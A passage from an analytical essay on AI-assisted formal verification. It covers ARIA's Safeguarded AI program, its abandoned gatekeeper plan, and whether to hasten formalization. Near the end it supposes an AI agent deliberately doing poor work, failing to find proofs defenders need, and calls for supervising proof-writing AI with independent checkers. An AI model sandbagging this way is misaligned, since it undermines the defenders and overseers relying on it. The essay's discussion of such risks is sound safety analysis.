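Cheap formalization would make the verifier much better and could help people draft specifications, for example by finding cases where two drafts disagree. It would not supply measurements of the world or settle what counts as harm. The proposals are therefore promising for login systems, cryptographic protocols and hardware with limited functions, but weak for an AI system that can talk to anyone about anything.

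### How ARIA's program changed

Safeguarded AI, ARIA's attempt to put these ideas into practice, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

The original plan included a dedicated machine-learning team, which would have worked from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call*. When the agency explained in November 2025 why it had dropped the plan, Dalrymple said that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected and that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default". He had thought he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants.

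ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models. By May 2026 Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was "less likely". The program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

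One planned tool is a database that accepts a claim only with its proof, so many AI agents can work in parallel without storing anything unproved. Other tools would show people a specification's hidden assumptions and awkward cases before they approve it. Ammann also wants the public to have a say in specifications, since someone has to decide which risks are acceptable.

The change is informative because ARIA had strong reason to believe in its original plan. It kept the mathematics but gave up, for now, on making proof a general condition for using powerful AI. It also concluded that the ability to write proofs was the part that least needed public money.

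### The argument for hastening formalization

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The case for applying this strategy to formalization has four premises:

1. Formalization protects more than it endangers.
2. It can arrive before the most dangerous AI systems.
3. Extra effort would make it arrive sooner.
4. The interval would be long enough to use.

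Hilton accepts a mild form of the first premise. He thinks the science that mathematical AI makes possible, such as software verification, is more useful for defense than science is on average. He doesn't expect specialized mathematical skill to transfer much to other abilities, though he considers it a significant possibility. He is more concerned that research on mathematical AI produces general discoveries in machine learning and prestige for AI companies. He suspects this is the main reason they have invested in mathematics.

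Better tools can have the same side effect. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's open-source toolkit to train their next models, and calls this a win for both sides. This helps verification, but those companies train general models, and a model that is better at mathematics can also be used for attacks like Anthropic's on HAWK. The premise holds best for work that AI companies can't easily turn into new abilities, such as replacing vulnerable software with verified software.

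Formalization is ahead of broad automation but not of AI hacking, so defenders can't count on finishing their work before capable attackers appear.

The third premise is the weakest when applied to proof-writing ability. Hilton says that companies and researchers have strong incentives to pursue mathematical AI anyway, so one more person in the field makes little difference, good or bad. ARIA acted on the same judgment. Its £18 million is less than two hours of the revenue that press reports attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer 2026.

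Public and charitable funders can make more difference where companies have less reason to spend. Renaissance Philanthropy paid for the formal statements of *Annals* theorems. Shafto, of DARPA's expMath program, told Mint that he wants to automate translation into formal language and break complex proofs into reusable parts. Both projects address fidelity and shared foundations, where formalization still falls short, though neither is mainly about AI safety.

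If routine formalization arrives before AI that can do most other work, whether the interval is long enough depends on how quickly people can put verified systems to use. NIST asked for new signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK was still a candidate in July 2026. A two-year interval would be too short for even one such competition. A company that controls its own software could move much faster.

Suppose that cheap formalization arrives 24 months before the more capable AI, and that organizations need 18 months to install verified software. They would then have six months of protection before that AI arrives. A funder could extend this to nine months by bringing formalization forward by three months, or to 15 months by halving the installation time. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it may be better to prepare for formalization than to hasten it.

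Hilton concludes that pursuing superhuman mathematical AI is "mildly preferable" to other work on AI capabilities. He wouldn't recommend it as a first choice to most people with the right skills unless they were going to work on capabilities anyway. His assessment seems about right for building stronger provers, but it understates the value of writing specifications and deploying verified software, which he wasn't assessing.

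### Two cases

If formalization arrives years before broadly capable AI, the best use of that time is to rebuild the most exposed systems. Defenders could start with operating systems, cryptographic libraries and the software that controls AI chips, then move on to power grids and laboratories. Requiring proofs for certain machines would also be more realistic, because regulators could test the requirements while mistakes were still tolerable. In this case it makes sense to hasten formalization, especially with specialised provers that can do little else.

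If the same models gain both abilities together, speeding up one speeds up the other. OpenAI produced its ten mathematical results with an internal version of Astra, and a version of Astra also completed some of the UK institute's simulated attacks. The AI that writes the proofs may therefore be the one people are worried about. It should not write the specifications unsupervised, and several independent checkers should verify its proofs.

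Preparation matters more in this second case because there is no quiet period for it. People would need to finish reviewing specifications before the model arrives, so that they could immediately set it to work on verified replacements. Ammann's program assumes that AI agents can help without being trusted blindly, but she admits that how much they help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. An agent that deliberately did poor work couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could fail to find the proofs that defenders need.

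The events of 2026 fit the second case better for mathematics and hacking, and the first case better for mathematics and most office work. A funder who doesn't know which case will matter more could start with specifications for widely used software. These specifications need expert attention now, and a stronger prover makes them more useful whether or not it has other abilities.
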